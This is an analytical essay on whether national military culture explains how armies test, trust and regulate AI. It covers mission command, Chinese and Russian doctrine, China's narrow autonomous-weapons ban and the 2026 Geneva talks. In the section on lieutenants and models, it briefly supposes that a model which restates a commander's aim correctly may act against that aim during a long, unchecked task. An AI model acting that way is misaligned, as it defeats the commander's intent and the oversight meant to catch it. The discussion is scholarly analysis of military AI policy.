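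If the theory can attribute one centralised army's eagerness for AI to distrust of people, and another's reluctance to distrust of machines, it predicts neither response, and no centralised army's behaviour could count as evidence against it. Armies that practise mission command raise the same difficulty, since their trust may depend on knowing the subordinate. There is also some doubt about which armies practise it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that true mission command centralises only the commander's intent, and that a military culture of centralising more than this may be a main reason armed forces struggle to adopt mission command.

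A defender could rescue the prediction by specifying which machines a centralised army should favour. It should welcome software that lets headquarters see and direct more, and resist weapons that keep choosing targets after losing contact. If such an army fielded the weapons and rejected the software, the theory would be wrong. This prediction can be tested, but causes other than culture also affect what armies choose. A leader who fears a coup would have the same preferences whatever his country's traditions, and an enemy who jams radio links gives any army a reason to want weapons that work without them.

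### War and the fear of coups

The simplest rival explanation is that states accept more risk with AI when they feel threatened and become careful again when the threat passes, whatever their traditions. Horowitz applies this idea to nuclear weapons. A state that is sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has little reason to risk automation, while one that is unsure, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be tempted to. If threat has a similar effect on conventional weapons, armies at war should grant more waivers, move trials to the front, and begin to test in similar ways even if their traditions are opposite.

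*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) similarly describes Western, Russian and Chinese approaches to military AI as ways of buying equipment that any army could in theory adopt, each "not merely a national characteristic". It treats Ukraine separately, as a wartime system that others could not reproduce without a comparable war. But the article pairs each of the three approaches with a single country or bloc, so its comparison cannot separate the effects of procurement from those of nationality.

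The danger explanation could also predict either more testing or less. As Horowitz points out, militaries want their systems to work, so a state that feels threatened might test more. Anyone who favors danger over culture as the explanation should also have to say beforehand which result they expect.

The explanation based on fear of coups gives more definite predictions. Talmadge (2016) argues in *Different Threats, Different Militaries* that rulers who fear their own officers promote the loyal over the able, restrict exercises, centralise command and discourage officers from sharing information. They do so even when a foreign enemy is dangerous, because a coup would remove them sooner. Talmadge was not writing about AI, but the argument extends easily to AI testing. Operational testing needs ordinary units, live weapons and honest reports. A ruler who fears a coup wants fewer armed units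 gathering to practise and already receives less honest reports.

Talmadge estimates a regime's fear of coups from the strength of its political institutions and its history of conflict with the army. Neither measure depends on how the army trains, so the explanation avoids the circularity of early work on strategic culture. It also distinguishes between kinds of autocracy. A strong single-party state has little to fear from coups and can risk realistic training, whereas a personal or military dictatorship often cannot.

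Some cases are hard to explain by national tradition. North and South Vietnam shared a language and centuries of history but organised their armies very differently, though Talmadge presents this comparison only as a check on whether her theory is plausible. The armies she places close to the professional ideal include those of North Vietnam, Israel and the United States, a grouping that national tradition does not easily explain. Between 1937 and 1941 Stalin organised the Soviet army to prevent coups. Once Germany had become the greater threat to his rule, he pushed the army towards practices suited to fighting, far faster than Gray thought a culture could change. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), which adds Iran and Iraq, Talmadge finds that practices can differ even between units of the same army.

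Fear among officers might also affect some kinds of AI more than others. Lim argues that any lies in officers' reports will carry over into planning software that depends on them, while targeting software trained mostly on sensor data is much less exposed. If fear is the cause, planning tools should fall short of expectations in service more often than targeting tools. An explanation based on a general national attitude to risk does not predict that difference.

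### Ding's software accidents

Another rival explanation is how the military buys software. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding traces several American military accidents to how late users had a say in the design. Under the "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it only near the end. Developers miss hazards because they do not know how crews will use the system, and confusing controls and known hazards remain because changing the design has become too expensive.

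The 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner by the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which killed 290 people, shows how this can happen. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, had argued that the system should display how fast a target's altitude was changing. He lost the argument, so operators had to compare altitude readings in their heads or on paper during combat. Jaffe recalled that the Navy's review of the software requirements amounted to one meeting of a few hours.

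Ding finds the same pattern in the Patriot air-defence system, which was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003, a quarter of its engagements there. The system had already had trouble telling friend from foe in training. In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* hit a tanker, and ten sailors died. Investigators criticised the destroyer's touch-screen steering, which the Navy had modernised without consulting its own specialists in how people use equipment.

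Ding's fourth case, Kessel Run, went well. This in-house US Air Force software unit builds programs in short cycles with constant user feedback. When its flight-planning tool faltered under the load of the 2021 Kabul evacuation, the team developed and installed fixes within 12 hours. The project it had replaced, begun in 2006, still involved users very little after a decade.

The study is useful here mainly because both projects belonged to the same service of the same country, so national culture cannot explain the difference between them. It does not show how large the effect of the development method is, because three of the four cases are accidents and Ding does not compare them with waterfall systems that ran safely for years. Ding also concedes that Kessel Run's success covers one mission in which a mistake would have done less harm. Organisational culture may still be part of the explanation,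 since Ding blames the survival of the waterfall method partly on contractors protecting their contracts and partly on officials who "grew up with" it.

If Ding is right, countries that use the same development method should have the same flaws in testing. Two countries that buy from the same contractor in the same way should miss the same hazards, even if only one has a tradition of mission command.

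### Auditors, courts and allies

The Pentagon's 153-page report on the *Vincennes* referred to the captain more than 70 times and never mentioned RCA, by Ding's count. Serving operators usually staff such inquiries, and they tend to avoid questions that would implicate senior procurement officials.

Three weeks after the shootdown, the GAO published a report on Aegis testing based on interviews it had finished months earlier. It listed many limits on the tests at RCA's site in New Jersey, which was on land and could not fire real missiles. Test crews could also work out roughly where and when a simulated threat would appear, partly because aircraft left the area beforehand. The military inquiry and the congressional audit examined the same ship system in the same country in the same year, but they differed in who conducted them and whether those people had any reason to protect the programme.

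A legislature with the power to audit weapons should produce fuller records of failure, and testers whose independence is protected by statute should stay in place even if a minister dislikes them. Courts can strengthen the effect if someone has standing to sue, though judges will often be reluctant to second-guess a military programme. Equally full records in states with weak parliaments would be evidence against this explanation. Calling such a legislature a product of national culture, as a defender of the cultural theory might, would absorb a rival explanation into the theory, as with the Soviet General Staff.

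States can adopt similar rules by copying one another, even if their beliefs differ. Horowitz notes that sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, and they cannot all share one military tradition. If copying explains the similarity, allies should adopt similar wording soon after the state they copy, and drop it when that state does. They may never create the offices or budgets needed to apply it. Adversaries also copy each other, as when the Pentagon took up Soviet ideas about precision weapons.

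### Armies that started at different times

The effects of experience may also be mistaken for those of culture. Horowitz describes a cycle in which people at first trust a new technology more than it deserves, then less than it deserves, and eventually about the right amount. In the American Civil War, for example, leading Union generals still preferred muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. Organisations affect how fast an army moves through the cycle. Training helps people see what a system can and cannot do, while an early accident can turn a bureaucracy against the whole technology.

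If one army began using AI five years before another, a comparison made today could show a gap in trust that looks like a national difference but closes as the second army gains experience. The model is only notional, as Horowitz says, and some technologies never go through a period of hype. But it provides a fair test of the cultural explanation, which predicts that the gap will remain between armies with similar experience.

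### How much one finding is worth

Many findings fit the cultural explanation and its rivals about equally well. Bayes' rule shows how much a particular finding should change a researcher's mind. The odds for an explanation are its probability divided by the probability of the alternatives. A new finding multiplies those odds by a ratio, the probability of the finding if the explanation is right divided by its probability if the alternatives are right. All the probabilities below are invented for illustration.

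Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that culture, rather than one of the rival explanations, is the main cause of how a state tests AI. The researcher then learns that the state has published principles for responsible military AI. If the probability of this finding is 0.6 under the cultural explanation and 0.5 under the rivals, the odds for culture increase by a factor of only 1.2, and the probability that culture is the main cause goes from 50% to about 55%.

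Now suppose independent testing survives a change of government, and that the probability of this is 0.9 if the cultural theory is right and 0.3 if the rival explanations are. The odds in favor of the cultural theory are multiplied by 3, which raises its probability from 50% to 75%. If the new government abolishes independent testing instead, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.7. The odds are then divided by 7, which lowers the theory's probability from 50% to 12.5%.

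Six independent findings like the published principles would provide about as much evidence as one surviving test office (1.2 to the power 6 is about 3). Six allies that copied their principles from the same document provide little more evidence than one ally would.

The asymmetry between 3 and 7 makes the surviving test office something like what political scientists call a "hoop test", which an explanation must pass to avoid being ruled out. Passing a "smoking gun" test, by contrast, strongly confirms an explanation. *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* (2014) points out that these labels are too categorical for a strict Bayesian, who is never completely certain that an explanation is true or false.

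The figure of 0.3 could be the average of very different probabilities under the rival explanations, such as 0.8 for legislatures, 0.4 for emulation and 0.1 each for danger, fear of coups and software practice. In that case, the test office's survival would multiply the odds of the cultural explanation over the legislative one by only about 1.1 (0.9 divided by 0.8). To distinguish between these two explanations, a researcher would need a state where independent testing survived without a statute to protect it.

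In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) give step-by-step guidance for using this reasoning in case studies, but warn that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously. An equally honest researcher could put 0.6 where the example has 0.9. Writing the numbers down at least shows where researchers disagree and makes it harder to raise a probability after seeing the result.

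### Ten states and closed archives

The United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, Israel and Ukraine differ in strategic tradition, the danger they face, type of regime, strength of legislature, alliances and how they buy software. Even if each factor had only two values, there would be 64 possible combinations, and ten states can fill at most ten of them. The factors also tend to occur together. For example, most of the states with strong legislatures are American allies.

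*Orchestrating Power* (2025), a comparison of the American, Chinese and Russian digital industries, treats culture and institutions as a combined cause. It disagrees with the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who gives institutions priority, citing the two Koreas. Its counterexample is Germany, where economic and social differences between east and west persist more than thirty years after their institutions merged. It attributes these differences to culture, but forty years under separate institutions could also have caused them.

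Studying one state before and after a change avoids part of the problem, because much of its history and tradition stays the same. Stalin's reversal and the Air Force's change of software method are therefore more informative than so few cases would usually be. But a war can change the threat, the budget and the leadership in the same month, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Unequal access to records is the other limit on comparison. Ding wanted to include accidents outside the United States but was limited partly by a lack of archives and people to interview. The published cases could therefore make Americans seem unusually careless with software, when their accidents may only be better documented. For China, *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), by researchers at Georgetown University's CSET, draws on thousands of procurement requests that the military published in 2023 and 2024. These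 requests show what the military wanted to buy, but not how its purchases performed in trials.

Democracies do not always disclose more than autocracies, either. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares several AI systems used for surveillance and targeting, and finds large gaps in public information about design, development and testing under every kind of regime. Less information about oversight was available for the Chinese and Russian systems, but also for Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify targets.

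When archives are closed, a lack of reports of independent testing is only weak evidence against the cultural explanation. In the invented example above, the probability that independent testing survives a change of government is 0.9 if the cultural explanation is right and 0.3 if its rival is. If outsiders would learn of such testing in only one case in ten, learning of it still triples the odds for culture. The probability of hearing nothing is 0.91 under the cultural explanation and 0.97 under its rival, so hearing nothing lowers the odds by only about 6%. In a fully open state, it would reduce them to a seventh.

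## Command traditions and the delegation of decisions to machines

American, British and Israeli doctrine endorses mission command, in which commanders set the goal and subordinates choose how to achieve it, whereas China and Russia have traditions of centralised command. If armies that trust junior officers also trust machines, the Americans, British and Israelis should be more willing to let AI choose how to achieve a goal. But an army can endorse mission command without practising it, and the reasons for trusting junior officers may not apply to software.

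### How mission command spread

Mission command began in Prussia. After Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806, reformers concluded that officers who waited for orders would lose to those who acted without them. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the general staff from 1857 to 1888, agreed for a more practical reason. Railways let him move armies too large for any headquarters to follow every part, and the telegraph could not keep up with troops on the march. He wanted an order to contain only what a subordinate could not decide for himself. The infantry regulations of 1888 made this approach standard. Its German name, *Auftragstaktik*, came from opponents who feared it would split the army into units fighting private battles.

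At Spicheren in August 1870, a Prussian division commander attacked what he took for a French rearguard, and neighbouring commanders joined in without asking. Moltke had not planned the battle, and the Germans lost more men than the French. But the French retreated, and the German army went on tolerating such attacks for the sake of initiative.

The American army took up the idea of mission command after Vietnam. It expected to fight a larger Soviet army in Germany with its own radios jammed, so its officers studied how the Germans had fought outnumbered on the Eastern Front, and in 1980 they consulted two former Wehrmacht generals, Hermann Balck and Friedrich von Mellenthin. In its 1982 field manual, the army told commanders to give subordinates an aim and leave them room to act. The British army wrote mission command into its doctrine in 1989, after reforms by Field Marshal Nigel Bagnall.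 Israeli officers came to it more through habits formed in the underground militias that preceded the state. In the 1956 Sinai campaign, the head of Southern Command sent an armoured brigade into action a day early, against the orders of the chief of staff, Moshe Dayan. Dayan was furious but let the attack continue.

This history is hard to reconcile with the idea that mission command expresses national character. Mission command started in Prussia, which was not known for valuing individual initiative, and the Americans and the British adopted it largely by copying Germany, their former enemy, because they feared the stronger Soviet Union. A defender of the cultural explanation can say that it appealed to them because their societies already valued individual initiative.

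### What the armies do

In *Transforming Command* (2011), the Israeli scholar Eitan Shamir compared the doctrine of mission command with its practice in the American, British and Israeli armies. All three had adopted the vocabulary, but their practice fell short of the doctrine because each army fitted the idea to its existing habits. American habits included detailed planning and a belief that good management could remove uncertainty.

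In 2002, Leonard Wong of the US Army War College found that the army required its company commanders to complete 297 days of mandatory training a year but gave them only 256 days for training. Such a schedule leaves a captain very little time to use his own judgment. *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), by Wong and Stephen Gerras, describes how many officers coped with such demands by reporting that they had met requirements when they had not. Officers who have learned to misreport training may well do the same with records of AI tests.

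Better communications have also drawn decisions upwards. In *Wired for War* (2009), P. W. Singer describes a four-star American general who spent two hours watching drone video of a compound and then chose the size of the bomb himself. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, Israeli critics complained of commanders who followed the fighting on screens far from the front, and of orders so theoretical that subordinates could not tell what to do. The British sociologist Anthony King views the change more favourably in *Command* (2019). He argues that modern operations are too complicated for one commander, so generals now share decisions with deputies and staff and keep in close touch with subordinates. But in his account too, it has become less typical for an officer to act alone on a superior's general intent.

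The German army itself did not keep to the tradition. In December 1941 Hitler forbade his generals outside Moscow to withdraw, and he interfered in ever smaller decisions as the war went on.

Armies that endorse mission command in their manuals don't always practice it, so a researcher who classifies armies by their manuals will get some of them wrong. AI could widen this gap between doctrine and practice. Software that gives a general the same information as a captain makes it easier for the general to make the captain's decisions, so an army that adopts AI eagerly could end up delegating less to its people.

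### A lieutenant and a model

Suppose a colonel in an army that practises mission command orders a lieutenant to keep the enemy from crossing a bridge before dark. He relies on much that the order doesn't state. He has trained with her and knows how she behaves under pressure. She knows why the bridge matters, so if the enemy starts crossing by boat, she will move to the riverbank. She also knows that if she acts recklessly, he can relieve her and a court can try her.

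Testers can run a model through the same situation thousands of times, which no colonel can do with a lieutenant, so in one respect they may know the model better than the colonel knows the lieutenant. But what they learn applies only to situations that resemble the tests. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes an American trial in which engineers spent six days training a system to detect approaching marines. The next day, eight marines tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. A human sentry who had never seen a box move on its own would still have known to investigate it, because he would have understood what he was guarding against.

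Language models can now draft a plan from a short statement of the aim, which weakens the objection that software cannot understand intent. However, a model that restates the aim correctly in a headquarters may still act against it during a long task that nobody is checking. The vision software in a small munition matches images and does not process the commander's intent.

Responsibility is harder to transfer to a machine than a decision is. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on things, which can disappoint us but cannot betray us as people can. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that when a sufficiently autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, nobody can fairly be blamed, because the programmer could not foresee the act, the commander did not choose it, and punishing the machine makes no sense. One reply is that armies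 already hold commanders responsible for weapons that nobody controls after release, such as mines, and can hold them responsible for using a machine they had no good reason to rely on. This answers the legal worry fairly well, but the machine still has no fear of punishment, which is part of what keeps a lieutenant careful.

Copies of one model also make the same mistakes. In an invented example, 100 lieutenants each have an independent 2% chance of misreading a situation. On average two will get it wrong, and the chance that all of them will is practically zero. If 100 drones carry the same model and receive the same misleading input, the average is still two, but there is a 2% chance that every drone gets it wrong at once. Mission command tolerates mistakes partly because they tend to stay local, so a commander who expects the same of software could badly underestimate the risk of delegating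 to it.

An army with long experience of mission command has reasons to trust lieutenants but doubt machines. It also has habits, such as stating an aim clearly and setting limits in advance, that would help it delegate to either. The tradition does not determine whether the reasons for doubt or the habits will matter more.

At least one weapon appealed to armies with opposite command traditions. Israel developed the Harpy drone and sold it to China in the 1990s. The Harpy circles over an area, detects radar signals and dives onto the transmitter without an operator's approval. Both countries expected to face enemy air defences, which explains their interest better than their beliefs about how much junior officers should decide.

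### China's doubts about its officers

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belong to the Communist Party rather than to the state. Xi Jinping commands them as chairman of the Central Military Commission. Below him, a unit's commander shares authority with a political officer of equal rank, and the unit's party committee takes major decisions collectively. In an emergency the commander may act on his own initiative, but he must afterwards report to the committee and justify his decision.

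The PLA has also bluntly criticized the people who hold these posts. Its newspapers have long repeated a slogan about the "five incapables": some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Dennis Blasko, a former American military attaché in Beijing, collected this and similar slogans in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019). The slogans refer to "some" officers and are meant to spur training, so they show what the leadership wants rather than how many officers are incompetent. Mission command also requires officers to understand a superior's intention and cope with surprises, so the PLA wants some of the same qualities that Moltke did, but within a much tighter system of control.

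An army with these doubts might turn to AI to make up for its officers' shortcomings, as Elsa Kania suggested in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). Chinese proposals for AI in headquarters are broadly consistent with that idea. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025), a Finnish study of Chinese and Russian military writing, describes proposals for an "intelligent command support system". The commander would define broad objectives, and the software would offer several plans for him to choose from and develop. Many writers go further and imagine "hybrid intelligence", in which human and machine command together.

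This arrangement looks much like mission command with software as the subordinate, except that the commander still picks the plan. Every modern army has sensors that produce more data than its staff can read, and these writers usually give that as the reason for the arrangement, rather than distrust of officers.

If the slogan is accurate, such software would not fully solve the problem, because an officer who cannot judge a situation also cannot tell whether a machine's plan suits it. He is likely to accept whatever the system recommends, and testing the software with capable officers would not reveal this.

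Some forecasts leave the commander with much less to do. In 2021 Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng divided the development of intelligentised warfare, the PLA's term for a future form of war organised around AI, into three phases. Until about 2030, AI would handle routine work such as intelligence analysis. Around the 2050s, drones and small swarms would fight increasingly outside human control. In a distant third phase, artificial general intelligence would take charge of whole formations and decide how to conduct operations. It is unclear where a party committee would fit into that third phase, or how collective decision-making could keep up with the speed Hu and Sun expect of future war.

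### Russia's automated command

Soviet officers saw command partly as calculation. Staffs worked from norms, such as the number of shells needed to suppress a target of a given size, and compared the two sides using a "correlation of forces". Such work suits computers, and the Soviet Union developed automated command systems, known by the Russian initials ASU, to plan and manage it. According to Puranen and Kukkola, the most advanced of these are expert systems, which apply rules people wrote beforehand and do not learn.

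Fixed rules suit centralised command well because headquarters decides what should happen in each case, writes it down, and can inspect the rule before anyone uses it. The machine then follows the rule more faithfully than a tired officer would. This kind of automation takes discretion away from subordinates without giving it to the machine.

The Soviet system called Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "dead hand", was meant to ensure nuclear retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leaders would activate it in a crisis, sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions, and the system would check whether contact with the General Staff had been lost. If all three conditions held, officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that transmitted the order to fire. Designers had considered a version with no people in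 it, but the Soviet Union did not build it, and left the last step to a few officers even though the state distrusted individual initiative.

Current Russian writers present AI as the successor to the ASU, but it lacks the one feature that made the ASU easy to control. Vasily Burenok, whom Puranen and Kukkola call Russia's leading theorist of military AI, describes it in terms of intuition, adaptability and self-learning. Others say it can make decisions with incomplete information as the situation changes. They want it to speed up command, direct fire more accurately, forecast threats and help plan procurement. A "Unified Information Space" would give commanders reliable data in near real time.

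Headquarters cannot read a learning system's rules in advance, because nobody wrote them. A general who liked the ASU because it did exactly what the General Staff had approved has good reason to dislike its successor, unless thorough testing can replace inspection of the rules. Puranen and Kukkola found that Russian authors generally give AI a supporting role in command and do not usually endorse merging human and machine decisions. The inability to inspect the rules may be the reason, but caution about unreliable software, which many Western officers share, is also enough to explain it.

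### Ten years of military journals

Puranen and Kukkola ask whether China and Russia are coming to share one idea of future war. They borrow from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists work within a shared "paradigm" until too many results contradict it. They define a paradigm of warfare as a shared conception of what war is like and what makes armed forces powerful. It rests on a few core assumptions, and wars serve as experiments that can overturn it.

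The study covered January 2014 to October 2024. The Russian texts came mainly from a database of military periodicals and from leading foreign policy journals, and the researchers used official strategies, laws and speeches as context. The Chinese texts were books, academic articles and shorter pieces from military magazines and newspapers, including the PLA's official daily. The researchers coded each reference to AI, grouped the codes into themes and condensed the themes into seven Russian and six Chinese core assumptions.

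| Subject | Russian writers | Chinese writers |
|---|---|---|
| Command | AI makes command faster and better informed | AI transforms the networks that link sensors, weapons and headquarters |
| Weapons | Robots of growing autonomy fill the battlefield | Unmanned and autonomous weapons replace crewed ones |
| Information | Information superiority decides wars | "Supremacy of intelligence" replaces information superiority, and minds become targets |
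| Military power | AI changes its quality | AI transforms it and lets China overtake the United States |
| Organisation | – | Mixed groups of people and machines replace large units and platforms |
| War below the threshold of open fighting | – | Economic, cyber and psychological attacks blur war and peace |
| Asymmetry | AI is a cheap answer to a richer opponent | – |
| Deterrence | AI could upset the nuclear balance | – |
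| Sovereignty | A great power needs its own AI | – |

A dash means only that the study lists no separate assumption on the subject. For example, Russian authors also write about psychological and hybrid warfare, but they tend to fit AI into their existing theories.

Writers in both countries expect AI to give a decisive advantage to whoever masters it first. They also say they want autonomous weapons because machines are cheaper than crews and do not get tired or frightened. Chinese writers add that software copied into a new drone needs no training. None of these reasons depends on a tradition of command. Pang Hongliang of China's National Defence University expects cheaper, less bloody wars to be more frequent, and imagines great powers fighting them largely with robots, at sea or in deserts.

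Chinese and Russian authors differ mainly in how much they expect AI to change war. Chinese authors expect it to change the whole form of war, including how armies organise themselves, a subject that Russian authors hardly discuss. Russian authors treat AI more as a powerful addition to existing forces. Some estimate that it could make weapons five to fifteen times as effective. Such a multiplier is easy to use in a correlation-of-forces calculation, but the range is so wide that 100 weapons could count as 500 or as 1,500.

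Puranen and Kukkola find the Chinese view of AI more visionary and "holistic" and the Russian view more traditional and technical. This does not fit well with Adamsky's argument that holistic thinking gave Soviet officers their early insight into precision weapons. If that style were a lasting part of Russian culture, Russian authors should have the more sweeping theory of AI. Puranen and Kukkola suggest that China sees AI as an opportunity because it is a rising power, while Russia sees more of a threat because it is defending an older status. The two countries' international positions seem to explain the difference at least as well as their habits of thought do.

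Puranen and Kukkola also find that Chinese and Russian writers measure their countries against the United States. Both groups take American projects to connect every sensor to every weapon as a baseline, and Puranen and Kukkola expect that a change in American views would probably alter Chinese and Russian ones. This looks like the way adversaries copied each other with precision weapons.

Journal articles are weak evidence of what an army will do, for different reasons in China and Russia. In China, the party and the PLA leadership officially define the current "form of warfare", so agreement among writers may show what they are allowed to write rather than what they believe. Russian debate is more varied, but the study acknowledges that it does not fully match the defence ministry's plans. While theorists wrote about winning through information, the ministry kept preparing for limited high-technology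 wars and nuclear deterrence, and Russia then fought a large conventional war in Ukraine. The study also does not report how many texts support each assumption, so readers cannot tell whether a view is common or held by a few prolific officers.

With those limits, the study provides some evidence about the prediction that a centralised army should welcome software for headquarters and resist weapons that choose targets while out of contact with commanders. Authors in both countries welcome the software, but they also look forward to autonomous weapons, and some Chinese authors expect swarms to operate beyond their commanders' control. This counts somewhat against the prediction, though only trials and purchases could show whether the generals agree.

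### Five conditions and one drone

In diplomacy, China has supported banning some autonomous weapons since at least 2018, but the ban it supports is very narrow. Lawfare, an American website on law and security, quotes the five characteristics that China listed in its 2018 position paper. The weapon must be lethal and autonomous, with no human intervention or control during "the entire process of executing a task". It must also be impossible to stop once started, kill "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets", and evolve by learning from its environment until its abilities exceed human expectations.

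In a 2022 working paper, China used nearly the same list to define "unacceptable" weapons, which it said states should prohibit. States would regulate the others and ensure "appropriate" human involvement, the same adjective the American standard applies to human judgment. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* reads the five conditions as cumulative, so a weapon is unacceptable only if it meets all of them. The 2022 paper also describes its list as open to additions. On the cumulative reading, a sixth condition would narrow the ban rather than broaden it.

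The Harpy shows how a highly autonomous weapon can avoid being classed as unacceptable. It is lethal, since it carries an explosive warhead. It is arguably autonomous, because no human needs to intervene between launch and impact, although a lawyer could object that the people who chose the area and the time controlled part of the task. Even if it had no recall signal, so that nobody could stop it, it would still not count as unacceptable, because it attacks only radars and does not learn.

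A designer could replace the radar seeker with a camera and a model trained to recognise soldiers. The drone would then attack people, and it might well mistake a farmer with a spade for a soldier with a rifle. But it would have a defined type of target, so it would not kill regardless of targets. If the engineers froze the model before launch, it would not evolve. A radio command to abort the attack would take the drone outside the ban on a third ground, even if the enemy usually jammed the radio.

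The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), describes these systems much more broadly, as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Both versions of the drone would plausibly fit this description. However, the description only sets the subject of discussion, while China's list defines what states should prohibit, so the two are not direct substitutes.

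A weapon that met all five of China's conditions would be useless to almost any commander. It would kill his own troops as readily as the enemy's, could not be stopped, and would develop in ways that nobody expected. China could therefore sincerely support a ban on such weapons and give up nothing. An article in Lawfare suggests that the ban would be symbolic and would implicitly legitimise any weapon that did not meet all five conditions. China's position is at least consistent with Chinese military writing, because nearly every weapon that Chinese military writers want before the distant third phase would remain legal.

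### Geneva, November 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Decisions require consensus, so any one state can block them. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to a meeting of the parties, calls the convention "irreplaceable" for dealing with the humanitarian problems of indiscriminate weapons and supports continuing work under it.

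Russia has been more openly opposed to new rules. Its basic argument, as reported in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), is that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. Under that law, an attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians whatever weapon he uses. In a 2024 working paper, Russia also insisted that the expert group balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and keep working by consensus. Supporters of a treaty answer that existing law was not written with machines that select targets in mind. They also doubt that a commander can work out from a general duty to distinguish how long, or over how wide an area, he may leave such a machine unsupervised.

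The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in a United Nations (2026) transcript. The CCW High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) traces the group's mandate to a decision of November 2023. The group was to prepare elements of a possible instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) urged the group to finish these elements "with a view to future negotiations".

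日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, summarises the elements. Autonomous weapons should operate under a responsible human chain of command. States should limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, keep the ability to switch the weapon off where feasible, and guard against automation bias. They cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. Much of this would be familiar to an officer trained in mission command, in which a commander delegates decisions within set limits and remains answerable for them. States with very different command traditions accepted these elements. The International Committee of the Red Cross objected that the group had mostly restated general principles and had left out a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict.

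Before the November conference, the United States proposed a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could apply such a text at once and revise it as technology changed. It also argued that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

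Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the last night of the meeting. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed the main parts of a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said that he lacked instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included prohibitions. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the meeting was closed, so the account of who objected to what rests largely on what delegates said.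 JURIST also reports that opposition from military powers including Russia and the United States prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

The parties decided that the expert group would draft an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, meeting for ten days each year, and then recommend whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. This was a small step forward, since the previous mandate had covered only elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

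Russia's diplomacy fits what its military authors write. They acknowledge the risk of an arms race in AI but regard falling behind as a threat to sovereignty, and a state that believes this will want to avoid binding limits. A cultural explanation is harder to sustain because the United States also resisted binding rules, despite having a different military tradition and making different arguments. Three weeks earlier, on 29 October, the General Assembly's disarmament committee had voted 163 to 5 to urge the convention's parties towards negotiations. The votes against came from an even stranger grouping of the United States, Israel, Russia, Belarus and North Korea, and China was among the nine that abstained.

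Command tradition cannot explain why the United States and Israel voted with North Korea. A wish to develop weapons without restrictions more easily explains the American, Israeli and Russian votes, and Belarus may simply have followed Russia, its ally. But China has as much reason as Russia to want that freedom, and it did not vote against. This may be because China's definition of the weapons is narrow, so it expects to keep nearly all of its own under a treaty and has less need to oppose talks about one.

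## The United States: one tradition, changing test rules

The American rules for testing weapons changed several times between May 2025 and June 2026, while American strategic culture presumably changed little. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of the independent test office's staff and adopted an AI strategy that prioritized speed. President Donald Trump then ordered a revision of the directive on autonomous weapons. Gray thought "culture" was too grand a word for anything that could change significantly within a decade, so by his definition culture alone can hardly have caused these changes. It might still have affected how far they went and who resisted them.

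### The test office of 1983

The Pentagon's main independent tester is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, traces the law to a series of weapons failures. The M16 rifle had jammed in combat in Vietnam. The Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, had done badly in trials, but the Army kept buying it. The Senate backed the new office by 91 votes to 5, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of both armed services committees, published by the U.S. Senate (2026). The director reports to Congress as well as to the secretary, which makes it harder for a programme manager to hide bad results from the legislators who approve the funding.

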